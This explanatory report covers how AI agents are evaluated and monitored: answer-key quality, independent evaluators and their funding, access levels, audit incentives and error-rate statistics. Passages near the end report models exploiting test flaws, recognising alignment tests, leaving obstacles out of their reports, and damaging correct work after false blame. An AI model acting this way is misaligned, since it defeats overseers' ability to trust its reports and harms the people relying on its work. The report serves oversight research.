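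Shared cases work better for questions with the same answer everywhere, such as whether two drugs interact dangerously, than for questions that depend on local policy. A clinic could buy the shared set and add 100 cases of its own, including requests its doctors found difficult and requests for which its policy is unusual.

Some companies prefer to evaluate their agents themselves. *Why serious AI builders are skipping third-party evals* (Wang, 2026) presents in-house evaluation as a competitive advantage. The operator has its own records, can ask its own experts what a policy means, and doesn't need to send confidential files to a vendor. It can also add a new test case the day after something goes wrong.

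The people who run an in-house test may work for the manager who bought the agent. A manager who promised savings is more likely to question the test after a low score than after a high one, which puts pressure on the testers. A developer that evaluates its own agent faces the same pressure, with more money at stake. An operator can reduce it by having its compliance or patient-safety staff choose the cases and by setting the required score before anyone runs the agent.

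LayerLens' *The Company That Builds the Agent Should Not Grade Its Homework* (2026) argues for outside evaluation software, which LayerLens sells. Its four requirements are that the software works with any developer's agents, keeps records nobody can secretly alter, can rerun exactly the same scenarios, and comes from a company whose income doesn't depend on how well the agents do. It classed Arize as an independent vendor a few weeks before the Dynatrace announcement, so independence can be short-lived. Software could meet all four requirements and still apply a wrong answer key.

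### What to ask about an answer key

A buyer can learn a lot by asking a vendor to pick ten reference answers at random and explain where each came from. The following questions apply to any of the products above:

1. Who wrote the answer, and what qualified them? If a language model drafted it, who checked it, and against what?
2. Which records could that person see, and could they answer "cannot tell"?
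3. Does the answer follow from law, professional knowledge or a customer's policy? If it is a policy, whose is it, and who approved it?
4. Did anyone change the answer after seeing what a product had said? If so, did they also recheck cases that the product had passed?
5. Does the vendor, its owner or any of its experts also work for the developer of a product in the test?
6. How many versions of the product did the developer try, and who chose which score to publish?
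7. If the vendor is sold or closes, can the buyer keep its own cases, the reference answers and the reasons for them?

A vendor may have good reasons to keep its test items secret, but it can answer most of a buyer's questions without revealing those items. If the vendor can't say where the correct answers came from, the buyer should have its own experts label a sample before using the score to approve an agent.

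## Independent evaluators: who pays them and what they may see

A hospital that doesn't trust a vendor's score can look for a report by an independent evaluator, which has less reason to flatter the product. But the evaluator may know no more than the vendor about which prescriptions a doctor should renew, and it often depends on the developer for access and sometimes for money.

### Testing a system, checking a claim and auditing a company

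People use "evaluation" for several kinds of work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the word only for measuring or analysing the properties of an AI system or the organisation that runs it. Verification means checking whether a specific claim is true. An audit is a systematic examination of an organisation's records, technology and claims, often against a standard, and it can include both evaluation and verification. An evaluator could do any of the three for the prescription-renewal agent.

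| Work | What the evaluator does | What the result can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a test | Gives the agent 500 invented patients and scores its decisions | How often the agent matches the evaluator's answer key | Whether the key is right and the patients are realistic |
| Checking the developer's test | Reruns the developer's cases and recalculates its claimed score of 96% | Whether the developer reported its score accurately | Whether the developer's key is right |
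| Auditing practices | Reads incident records, interviews staff and checks who approves each release | Whether the company follows its own rules and looks for errors | How often the agent is right |

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes third-party assessments as a way to confirm a developer's evaluations or its claims about critical safety capabilities and safeguards. This confirmation is useful if the developer might have exaggerated. But if the developer's answer key wrongly counts the metformin renewal as correct, an evaluator who faithfully reruns the test will get the same wrong score. To catch the error, someone who knows about kidneys has to read the key.

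The best-known independent evaluators specialise in safety. They include METR, Apollo Research (which tests models for deception) and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Their staff know how to build tests, draw out a model's best performance and read long transcripts. They could probably discover that an agent renewing prescriptions had falsely claimed to check for drug interactions, but they would need a pharmacist to tell them whether the interaction it missed was dangerous.

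In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) want governments or accreditation bodies to license evaluators for defined kinds of work. An organisation approved to evaluate AI tutors in classrooms would not automatically be allowed to assess a company's cyber tools. If no single organisation knew enough, several could share the work, with one of them accountable for the result. Kalkar and colleagues also suggest slipping simulated cases into evaluators' routine work, so that they don't know when someone is testing them. Huang and colleagues similarly used hidden claims to measure how often their experts were right.

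Under this proposal, a finding would apply only to the version, setting and users that the evaluator examined. A good safety report on a language model would not show whether an agent built on it renews prescriptions correctly, and a good result at one clinic would not apply to another whose records have different gaps. Brundage and colleagues, who write about auditing the developers of the most capable models, agree that high-risk uses need their own sector-specific checks.

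### Who pays for the evaluations in system cards

When developers release a model, they often publish a system card, a document that describes the model's behaviour and risks. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* maps every evaluation cited in 75 of these cards to the organisation that carried it out and to that organisation's funders. Developers carried out 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves, an average of nearly five per card, compared with roughly two by outsiders.

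The same few outside evaluators appear in several developers' cards, and some receive money from developers they help evaluate. Most of the visible funding comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and the mapping found significantly more concentration than chance would produce. An evaluator that relies on grants doesn't have to please customers, but its funders can still influence which risks it studies. For example, a foundation concerned about engineered pandemics may have no interest in prescription renewals.

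These figures give every evaluation equal weight, so a quick benchmark run counts as much as a month of expert testing. The map also depends on what developers chose to cite. If a developer commissioned an outside test and left a bad result out of its card, the test would not appear.

The map also omits undisclosed ties, because it includes only funding that evaluators and funders have made public. An evaluator might have an undisclosed consulting contract with a developer, or free use of its models. The known number of evaluators with a financial link to a developer is therefore a minimum. Hidden funding could also make the field either more or less concentrated than it appears, depending on whether the money comes from the usual sources or new ones.

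A financial tie between an evaluator and a company it evaluates can matter even when it is disclosed. The research organisation Epoch AI approached several potential funders for FrontierMath, its set of difficult mathematics problems, before it partnered with OpenAI. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 of the questions, owns them, and has access to the questions and solutions except for a holdout set of 50. This access isn't evidence that OpenAI trained on the questions, but readers need to know about it to interpret OpenAI's score on the benchmark.

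### What an evaluator may see

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: the model, information about it, and time. With black-box access, an evaluator can send the model requests and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. White-box access is complete and lets the evaluator train the model further. The paper combines these three types of model access with different amounts of information to define three access levels.

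| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A release with a large jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the evaluation |

They developed these levels for tests of dangerous capabilities. To judge whether an agent renews the right prescriptions, an evaluator probably needs the exact version, the logs and the patients' records more than the model's internal workings. The version matters because developers change their systems often. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

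Logs can change how a score should be interpreted, as an example in OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) shows. METR estimates the longest task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete reliably. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from exploiting flaws in the tests. Not counting those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

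In the other example, Apollo told GPT-5.5 that a high score might cause its developer to block its release or make it unlearn the ability. The model still answered correctly, which suggested that it was not underperforming on purpose. But Apollo could read the model's reasoning, and it found moderate or stronger signs that the model recognised an alignment test in 52% of those samples and in none of the comparison samples. The correct answers are therefore weaker evidence of what the model would do when it doesn't suspect a test.

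The time evaluators get ranges from none before release to more than 20 working days. Apollo and AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. An evaluator can run an existing automated test in that time but can't easily produce new expert answers. The 2,000 hours of expert review in the earlier budget would take 50 doctors a 40-hour week.

The clinics hold much of the information an evaluator needs, including complaints, incident reports and records of what happened when a doctor overruled the renewal agent. The evaluator may also need to learn from the developer how it built and tested the agent. Kalkar and colleagues describe an audit by Michigan's auditor general of an algorithm used by the state's unemployment insurance agency. The agency relied on an outside developer, FAST Enterprises, for its data and failed to give the auditors complete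 and timely information. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want the law to make developers share information with evaluators of systems that other organisations have deployed.

Giving evaluators access could expose developers' secrets or help someone defeat a model's safeguards, and it takes up employees' time. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these problems with measures common in other industries, such as confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts, supervised reading rooms and a single employee who deals with the evaluator. Some of the privacy techniques described earlier would also help.

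*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that most outside evaluations of frontier AI have so far involved no access to developers' live internal systems. That may be changing, because in September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to placing independent evaluators inside their companies with privileges similar to an employee's. Kalkar and colleagues report that tensions have already appeared over what these evaluators may publish.

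An evaluator who has full access but can't publish unfavorable findings is of little use to a hospital. Kalkar and colleagues propose giving the full report to the evaluated company and to the body that oversees evaluators. A hospital would get the findings about its own use of the system, without the developer's secrets, and the public would get a statement of the scope, the overall result and the limitations. Developers could challenge a finding but not suppress it. An arbitration authority would settle disputes over access. If evidence was still missing, the evaluator could report that it didn't have enough to reach a conclusion, so a developer could not pass by withholding evidence.

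### Four guides for different jobs

Four of these documents advise on how outsiders should examine AI. Charnock and colleagues and Brundage and colleagues each published proposals in January 2026, OpenAI published a playbook in May, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Best Practice* in July. The network's members are the European Union and nine countries, including the United States, Britain and Japan.

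| Guide | Intended for | Main recommendations | Relevance to correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charnock and colleagues | Tests of dangerous capabilities | More access for riskier releases | Better access reduces missed dangers and false alarms |
| Brundage and colleagues | Audits of leading developers | Deep access, independence and stated levels of assurance | Auditors should be able to set their own criteria |
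| OpenAI | Tests of frontier models' capabilities and safeguards | Report the claim, the system tested, the budget and the checks for invalid results | Wrong reference answers are among the faults to look for |
| International Network | Existing automated tests of language models | Define what the test measures, then choose, run and debug it | Compare automated scores with human judgments on a representative sample |

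The network gives the most direct advice about correctness, and warns that automation can lead evaluators to measure whatever a machine can easily score. Its guidance does not cover agents or any assessment that needs domain expertise, though it says many of its practices apply to agents too. Evaluating a renewal agent would fall under both exclusions.

OpenAI's playbook contains the most material about agents. Much of it concerns the harness, meaning the tools, memory and control program around a model. In one of AISI's hacking tests, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising. An evaluator looking for dangerous abilities should therefore use the strongest setup available. A clinic instead needs a test with the tools, records and budget its own agent will have.

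OpenAI has an interest in how others test its models, and it asks capability evaluators to include at least one run with its own coding agent, Codex. Its advice to disclose the setup and validity checks is still sound, and evaluators can follow it while choosing different tests. Brundage and colleagues propose more independence for auditors, who would not have to accept methods the company chose in advance.

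They also grade audits by how much an outsider can rely on them. The lowest of their four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1, matches the best current practice. AAL-2, their near-term goal for the leading developers, uses more confidential information and relies less on what the company says. The two highest levels are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company, but not honest mistakes in an answer key.

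### The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence that payment affects what auditors report comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to commission audits and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in which a randomly selected group of plants used an alternative system while others kept the old one.

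For the selected plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Separate technical staff then repeated the auditors' measurements at a random sample of the plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but 59% did according to the repeat measurements. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants then reduced their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a favourable report.

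The incentive that corrupted those audits also exists in AI evaluation. A developer that picks its evaluator, pays it and decides whether to hire it again can reward leniency without asking for it. Someone other than the developer could assign evaluators and pay them a fixed fee, as the researchers did in Gujarat. Random assignment would be harder, because few organisations are qualified and some already have ties to the developers. The experiment also changed several things at once, so it can't show how well central payment would work without the repeat checks.

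Those checks relied on having something to measure. A technician who returns to a chimney can sample the same pollutant with the same kind of instrument, and the law sets a limit. If two teams of doctors judge the same 100 decisions by a renewal agent and disagree on 20, the disagreement alone doesn't show whether the first team was lenient or the cases were hard. HealthBench's physicians disagreed slightly more often than that, even though they were not working for an audit client they had reason to favor.

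The direction of the disagreements can suggest whether the team hired by the developer is more lenient than the other. If both teams applied the same standard and differed only by chance, each would be more lenient on about ten of the 20 disputed cases. The developer's team would be more lenient on 18 or more in only about one in 5,000 such comparisons, so chance would be a poor explanation for that result. The second team might still be unusually strict, so a third would have to judge the same cases. Repeat checks are simpler for the parts of an evaluation that leave a record, such as whether the evaluator ran every case or left some out of the score.

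### Separating the payer from the evaluator

Kalkar and colleagues (November 2026) compare the current market for AI evaluation to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and could go to another agency if the first didn't give them the top rating.

The proposed remedy has much in common with the Gujarat experiment. The law would require companies to pay fees into a pooled fund before any evaluation. One body would decide which evaluators qualify, and a separately governed fund administrator would choose and pay an evaluator for each job. A protected reserve would finance repeat evaluations that neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto. Evaluators could not sell a company advice on fixing the problems they found, and their staff could not work on evaluations of companies in which they held shares.

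For the funding, Kalkar and colleagues draw on five existing arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Lesson or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees financial auditors | Public companies and broker-dealers, by law | Compulsory fees make the overseer's income secure |
| Expert reviews for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority | The reviewed firm | The regulator can order a review and appoint the reviewer, but sometimes the firm appoints it |
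| Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals over content | Meta, through an irrevocable trust | The trust holds the members' contracts, but the board needs Meta to keep adding money |
| International Accord on safety in garment factories | Member brands, on a sliding scale | Brands join voluntarily |
| Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution | The US government and the motor industry | Committees review projects independently of the sponsors |

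The accounting board is only a partial precedent for the proposed AI fund. Its fees pay for the supervision of auditors, but each company still hires and pays its own auditor. The AI fund would go further, because companies would not choose their evaluators. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* also suggests a common fund paid for by the leading AI companies. Companies would keep some influence over any such fund if they could stop contributing, so Kalkar and colleagues want compulsory fees.

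Other proposals would let developers keep paying evaluators directly, at least for now. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) notes that the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of third-party evaluators, has proposed minimum conditions on access, recusal and payments that depend on the result. Such rules can stop a developer from paying extra for a good report, but not from hiring a different evaluator after a bad one. To prevent this, Brundage and colleagues would add standard contracts. They would also require disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors.

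Of these, only the pooled fund removes the developer's choice entirely, but it needs legislation and several institutions that don't exist yet. Its four proposers also have an interest in it, because they all belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation and a legal requirement would bring work to their field.

American states have started to legislate. A California law passed in September 2026 lets evaluators earn official status but doesn't require anyone to use them, and Connecticut is starting a pilot with up to five approved organisations. Illinois will require large frontier developers to have a yearly audit by a competent and financially independent third party from 2028. The audit will cover compliance with the law's rules on catastrophic risk, so it won't establish whether a model gives correct medical or legal answers.

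Kalkar and colleagues criticise this emphasis on catastrophe, citing draft legislation that Anthropic suggested to Congress. Under the draft, the government would act only on an imminent danger of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from an AI-enabled biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control. It would not cover an agent that wrongly renewed thousands of prescriptions, however many patients were harmed.

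### What the White House accord requires

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI company (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers that companies should have: internal controls on their models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that oversees everything. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding.

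The companies agreed on dates in early December (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*; Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

| Date | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
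| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A hospital may therefore learn in January that its supplier has an auditor, but wait much longer for the findings.

Auditors have criticised the accord. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it doesn't define who is qualified to do assessments, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. One might even hire the firm that helped design its controls. Desai's firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm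 A-LIGN, also calls for rules, and argues that a credible market would keep careless auditors from undercutting careful ones.

Both firms would benefit from standards that exclude cheaper competitors, but their criticism is easy to check against the accord, which does lack those definitions. Desai also concedes that an expensive process could shut out smaller developers. Even with better definitions, the accord would not test professional work. Its auditors will assess whether safety controls function, so a company could pass while its model gave bad advice about metformin.

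### Whether evaluations lend credibility that developers haven't earned

Some critics think outside evaluations do more harm than good. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay by a campaigner at ControlAI, a group concerned with the risk of human extinction from AI, argues that evaluators make developers look responsible without being able to stop them. In its view, evaluators have reason to avoid conflict with developers because they depend on them for access. It also argues that if no one may object to a model until it has been tested for danger, the burden of proof falls on the public, when the developer should have to show that the model is safe. The essay quotes AISI's own statement that its evaluations are "not comprehensive assessments of an AI system's safety".

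The essay adds that evaluations can achieve little until laws require them and attach consequences to the results. Defenders reply that it is easier for lawmakers to require something that already exists, and that without working evaluators a law would have no one to enforce it. Illinois's audit requirement supports them on this point. Evaluations with no legal force have also led developers to change some models. Brundage and colleagues report that AISI and the US government's CAISI found safety problems before models were released, and that developers then fixed them.

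The critics' case is stronger on independence. Kalkar and colleagues favour outside evaluation, but they also worry that evaluators and developers' employees share social circles and ideas about which risks matter. Defenders answer that expertise is scarce and that financial regulators hire from banks for the same reason. Scarcity explains the overlap, but people who have worked together may still overlook the same problems, even when developers don't pay the evaluators.

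In ordinary professional work, an accurate report can mislead if a seller uses it to support a claim that nobody tested. A company selling a renewal agent could truthfully advertise that a respected institute had examined the underlying model, even if the institute had looked only at hacking and biological weapons. Kalkar and colleagues' proposed public statement would make this harder by requiring a list of what the evaluator left out. For the renewal agent, that list should include patients whose blood tests are in another hospital's files, unless someone has tested how the agent handles them.

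## What operators can learn by monitoring agents in use

An independent evaluator usually examines an agent for a few days or weeks, on selected cases. The operator sees every request for as long as it uses the agent, including kinds that no test builder thought of. But those requests arrive without reference answers. A group of clinics can count the prescriptions its agent renewed last month, but it can't tell how many of them the agent should have refused unless somebody investigates.

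### The signals an operator has

| Signal | What it reveals | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of the agent's steps | Whether the agent checked the pharmacy record, asked about side effects and sent the order | Whether the decision was right |
| Staff overrides | Cases in which an employee disagreed with the agent | Who was right, and what employees approved without looking closely |
| Complaints | Problems that a customer noticed and reported | Errors that customers can't recognise |
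| Incidents, such as an injured patient | Serious failures, often with an investigation of the cause | Harm that nobody connected with the agent |
| Later outcomes | What happened to the patient or the loan | What would have happened after a different decision |

Relying on complaints can lead an operator to make an agent less safe. A patient whom the agent wrongly refuses has a reason to complain, but the woman with failing kidneys is unlikely to, because she got the metformin she asked for. If the clinics adjusted the agent until complaints fell, it would probably renew more prescriptions, including more that it should refuse.

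Operators can also use logs to find what an agent left out of its own summary. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that these two models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than an earlier model. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions. If a renewal agent couldn't reach the pharmacy database and renewed a prescription anyway, its report might not mention the failed lookup. A program that lists every failed lookup in the log would still find the case.

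### Why later outcomes mislead

Outcomes can provide evidence of whether a decision was right without depending on a reviewer's opinion, but they can take years to appear. A borrower may repay a loan for two years before defaulting, and by then the bank may have replaced the model.

Luck also affects outcomes, so an outcome doesn't always show whether the decision was right. Doctors avoid metformin in patients with failing kidneys mainly because it can cause a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. This complication is rare, so most patients whose prescriptions are wrongly renewed will show no harm. An operator that relies on injuries to detect errors will count nearly all of those renewals as successes.

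The agent's action also determines which outcome the operator gets to see. Let A be 1 if a bank's agent approves a loan and 0 if it refuses, and let Y(1) be 1 if the applicant would repay an approved loan. The bank can measure

P(Y(1) = 1 | A = 1),

the share of approved applicants who repay. To judge its refusals it needs

P(Y(1) = 1 | A = 0),

but it never observes Y(1) for anyone it refused. Suppose the agent approves 800 of 1,000 applicants and 760 of them repay. The bank sees a 95% success rate. Perhaps 20 of the 200 refused applicants would have repaid, or perhaps 180 would have. The bank's records would be the same in both cases.

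A bank can estimate how many of the applicants its agent refuses would have repaid by approving a small random share of them. If it lends to 200 and 120 repay, then about 60% of all the refused applicants would probably have repaid, give or take seven percentage points, but the bank loses money on the 80 who default. It could instead check whether refused applicants repaid a loan from another lender, but those who found one were probably better risks than the rest.

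A clinic can't renew a drug it believes to be dangerous just to see what happens, but it could assign ordinary requests at random to the agent or to doctors and compare how many patients in each group end up in hospital. If the true rates were 1% for the doctors' patients and 1.5% for the agent's, the clinic would need about 7,700 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few medical AI products have had any such test. *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* (Shroff, 2026) reports that of 1,357 AI-enabled devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), only 34 had links to registered prospective trials. Only three had an evaluation based on outcomes that matter to patients, such as death, illness or readmission.

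### Microsoft's cases with established diagnoses

Test builders can avoid the wait by using old cases in which doctors have already established the diagnosis. Microsoft did this to test MAI-DxO, a system in which a language model plays several doctors discussing a case. The test results appeared in *Science* in October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*, the system found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 complex cases. Physicians found it in 36% with textbooks and online references and in 22% without them. On a separate set of more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

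*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes the method in an earlier version of the study. The agent receives two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests until it commits to a diagnosis. A second language model, the gatekeeper, has the full case file and reveals only what the agent asks for. A third model compares the agent's diagnosis with the published one and counts it as correct if the patient's treatment would stay largely the same. Physicians checked this grader on 112 diagnoses and disagreed with it on five, four of which they thought it had graded too strictly.

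The complex cases come from teaching articles in *The New England Journal of Medicine*. Nori and colleagues took 304 consecutive cases published between 2017 and 2025, so they could not pick the ones that suited their system. The journal, however, chooses cases for their difficulty and teaching value. The researchers acknowledge that they could not measure false alarms because none of the patients was healthy or had a harmless condition.

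False alarms matter a great deal in ordinary practice. Suppose 10 of 1,000 people at a walk-in clinic have a serious disease. An agent that recognises nine of them but wrongly diagnoses it in 10% of the other 990 would raise 99 false alarms. A test made up of journal cases would measure only how the agent did with patients like the ten who are ill.

Microsoft's emergency cases make the test more like routine work. They come from de-identified hospital records, according to *SDBench* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues), the benchmark's web page. But a hospital record usually contains the treating doctors' conclusion, often without the laboratory proof or expert discussion that a journal article would include, so a mistaken conclusion could become the reference answer.

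The gatekeeper also makes evidence easier to get than it is in a clinic. In the metformin case, an agent that asked for a kidney result would get one immediately, whereas the clinics would have to send the patient for a blood test. When the agent orders a test that the original doctors never did, the gatekeeper generates a realistic result that fits the rest of the case. Physicians reviewed 508 of its responses, including both real and generated results, and judged that none gave away the diagnosis. But because the gatekeeper has the published diagnosis and generates results consistent with the case, an agent looking for evidence against that diagnosis is unlikely to find any.

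Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent evaluations. The study should include patients with minor complaints, whom the journal leaves out. But it will judge the system against the opinions of doctors, who may disagree, instead of established diagnoses, at least until later tests settle the harder cases. EconoTimes reports that Microsoft has not given a start date.

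### Errors among the cases nobody flagged

Operators often have staff review cases that look suspicious, for example because a patient mentioned a new symptom or the agent took unusually long. This is a good way to find errors but a poor way to estimate how many there are. Suppose an agent makes 200 errors in 10,000 decisions, and staff find 40 of them by reviewing 500 flagged decisions. The error rate among the reviewed decisions is 8%, four times the overall rate of 2%, and the review misses the other 160 errors.

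| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |
| Actual errors | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Actual error rate | 8.0% | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| Errors the operator knows about | 40 | 0 | 40 |

The operator records 40 errors in 10,000 decisions, or 0.4%, when the true rate is 2%. This rate also depends on how many cases staff look at. If they flagged another 500 decisions and found 30 more errors, the recorded rate would rise to 0.7% even though the agent had not changed.

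A random sample of the unflagged decisions fills the gap. If staff review 500 of those 9,500, they can expect to find about eight errors. Each sampled decision represents 19 unflagged ones, so the estimated total is

40 + 8 × (9,500 / 500) = 192 errors,

or 1.9%. Chance could easily have produced a few more or fewer errors in the sample, and the 95% confidence interval for the overall rate runs from about 1.1% to 3.4%. Even the low end is well above 0.4%. Reviewing 1,000 decisions entirely at random would give a slightly narrower interval, but staff would find about 20 errors to correct instead of 48.

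Epic, a company that sells software for patient records, supplied hundreds of US hospitals with a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's alerts with the records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays. The model raised an alert in 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the stays with sepsis.

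By reviewing alerts, a hospital could have discovered that only 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis. To find the 1,709 stays with sepsis that the model missed, someone had to check patients without alerts. Wong and colleagues also found that 63% of the time, the model gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it. Epic had reported 76% to 83%.

A later study at the same university, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), found that the timing of a prediction can inflate its apparent accuracy. Epic's model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. When they counted only predictions made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a standard test for infection, the figure fell to 53%, barely better than chance. The model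 seems to have relied partly on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. An operator therefore needs to record what information an agent had at the time of each decision, because a good score may come from work that staff had already done.

Many hospitals still don't check their models this way. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analysed a national survey and found that 61% of hospitals using predictive models had tested the models' accuracy on local data. Only 44% had tested them for bias.

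### The rule of three

An operator may review a random sample and find no errors at all. This doesn't mean the agent makes none. If the true error rate is p, the chance that n random cases contain no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a clean sample 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

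p ≈ 3/n.

Under the statistical rule of three, an operator who finds no errors in 300 cases can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. To show with the same confidence that it is below 1 in 1,000, the operator needs about 3,000 cases without an error.

Even an agent that errs only once in 10,000 cases can fail such a test, because a sample of 3,000 will contain at least one error about 26% of the time. To reach the same conclusion, the operator then needs about 4,700 cases if they contain one error, or 6,300 if they contain two. Planning for a larger sample is safer than stopping the count after the last clean case.

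All of these cases need correct verdicts. If reviewers recognise only half of the errors, finding none in 3,000 cases shows that the error rate is below about 2 in 1,000, not 1 in 1,000. Reviewers can also object to correct decisions. If they did so 1% of the time, they would report about 30 errors in 3,000 cases even if the agent had made none, so somebody has to settle each disputed case. Reviewers who never see results from other hospitals can approve any number of renewals like the metformin patient's without learning how common such errors are.

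Reviewing 3,000 cases at five minutes each takes 250 hours, but five minutes isn't enough to request and read a hospital file. The result also applies only to the agent version and the kinds of patients that the staff sampled.

### Reviewers who defer to the AI

Most monitoring assumes that a reviewer will notice a bad recommendation. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* by having 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Part of each gap exists because correct suggestions helped, but even experts often followed the wrong ones.

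A falling override rate can mean that the agent is making fewer errors or that reviewers are catching fewer of them. Suppose an agent makes 200 errors a month and its reviewers catch 40% of them, which gives 80 overrides. If the reviewers come to trust the agent and catch only 20%, overrides fall to 40. The operator's dashboard would show an improvement, even though the errors reaching patients had risen from 120 to 160 a month.

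An operator can measure how much doctors defer to the agent by having them decide a random share of cases before they see its recommendation. It can also plant wrong recommendations in the review queue, with safeguards to keep them from reaching a pharmacy. If reviewers catch 80 real errors and 12 of the 30 planted ones, there were probably about 80 / 0.4 = 200 real errors. This estimate works only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones.

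### Agents that spoil correct work when someone blames them

Agents can also be too deferential, which is a risk when an operator sends them corrections. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, tested 14 models on 365 tasks in which an agent has correct work in front of it and then receives a false accusation. In some tasks the agent has just done the work, and in others it inherits the work and saved evidence from an earlier session. The agent can never access the facts that would settle the accusation, which may be on another company's dashboard, for example. The right response is to leave the work alone and ask for evidence.

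In one task, a manager blames a website's security certificate for a fault. The certificate has no replacement, so removing it would cut off secure connections to the site. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged these constraints and removed the certificate anyway. Mao and colleagues measured the harm by trying the same 60 connections on the final system, so this part of the score didn't depend on a model grader.

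The share of runs in which an agent damaged correct work ranged from 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 60.06% for MiniMax-M2.7, with GPT-5.6 Sol at 48.2%. Weaker models usually accepted the blame and then made the harmful change. Stronger models did less damage, but often did it after finding the evidence that their work was right, as in more than half of the damaging runs by Claude Opus 5. Accusations were especially effective in a project's own instruction files, where agents accepted them and made the destructive change in 39.7% of runs.

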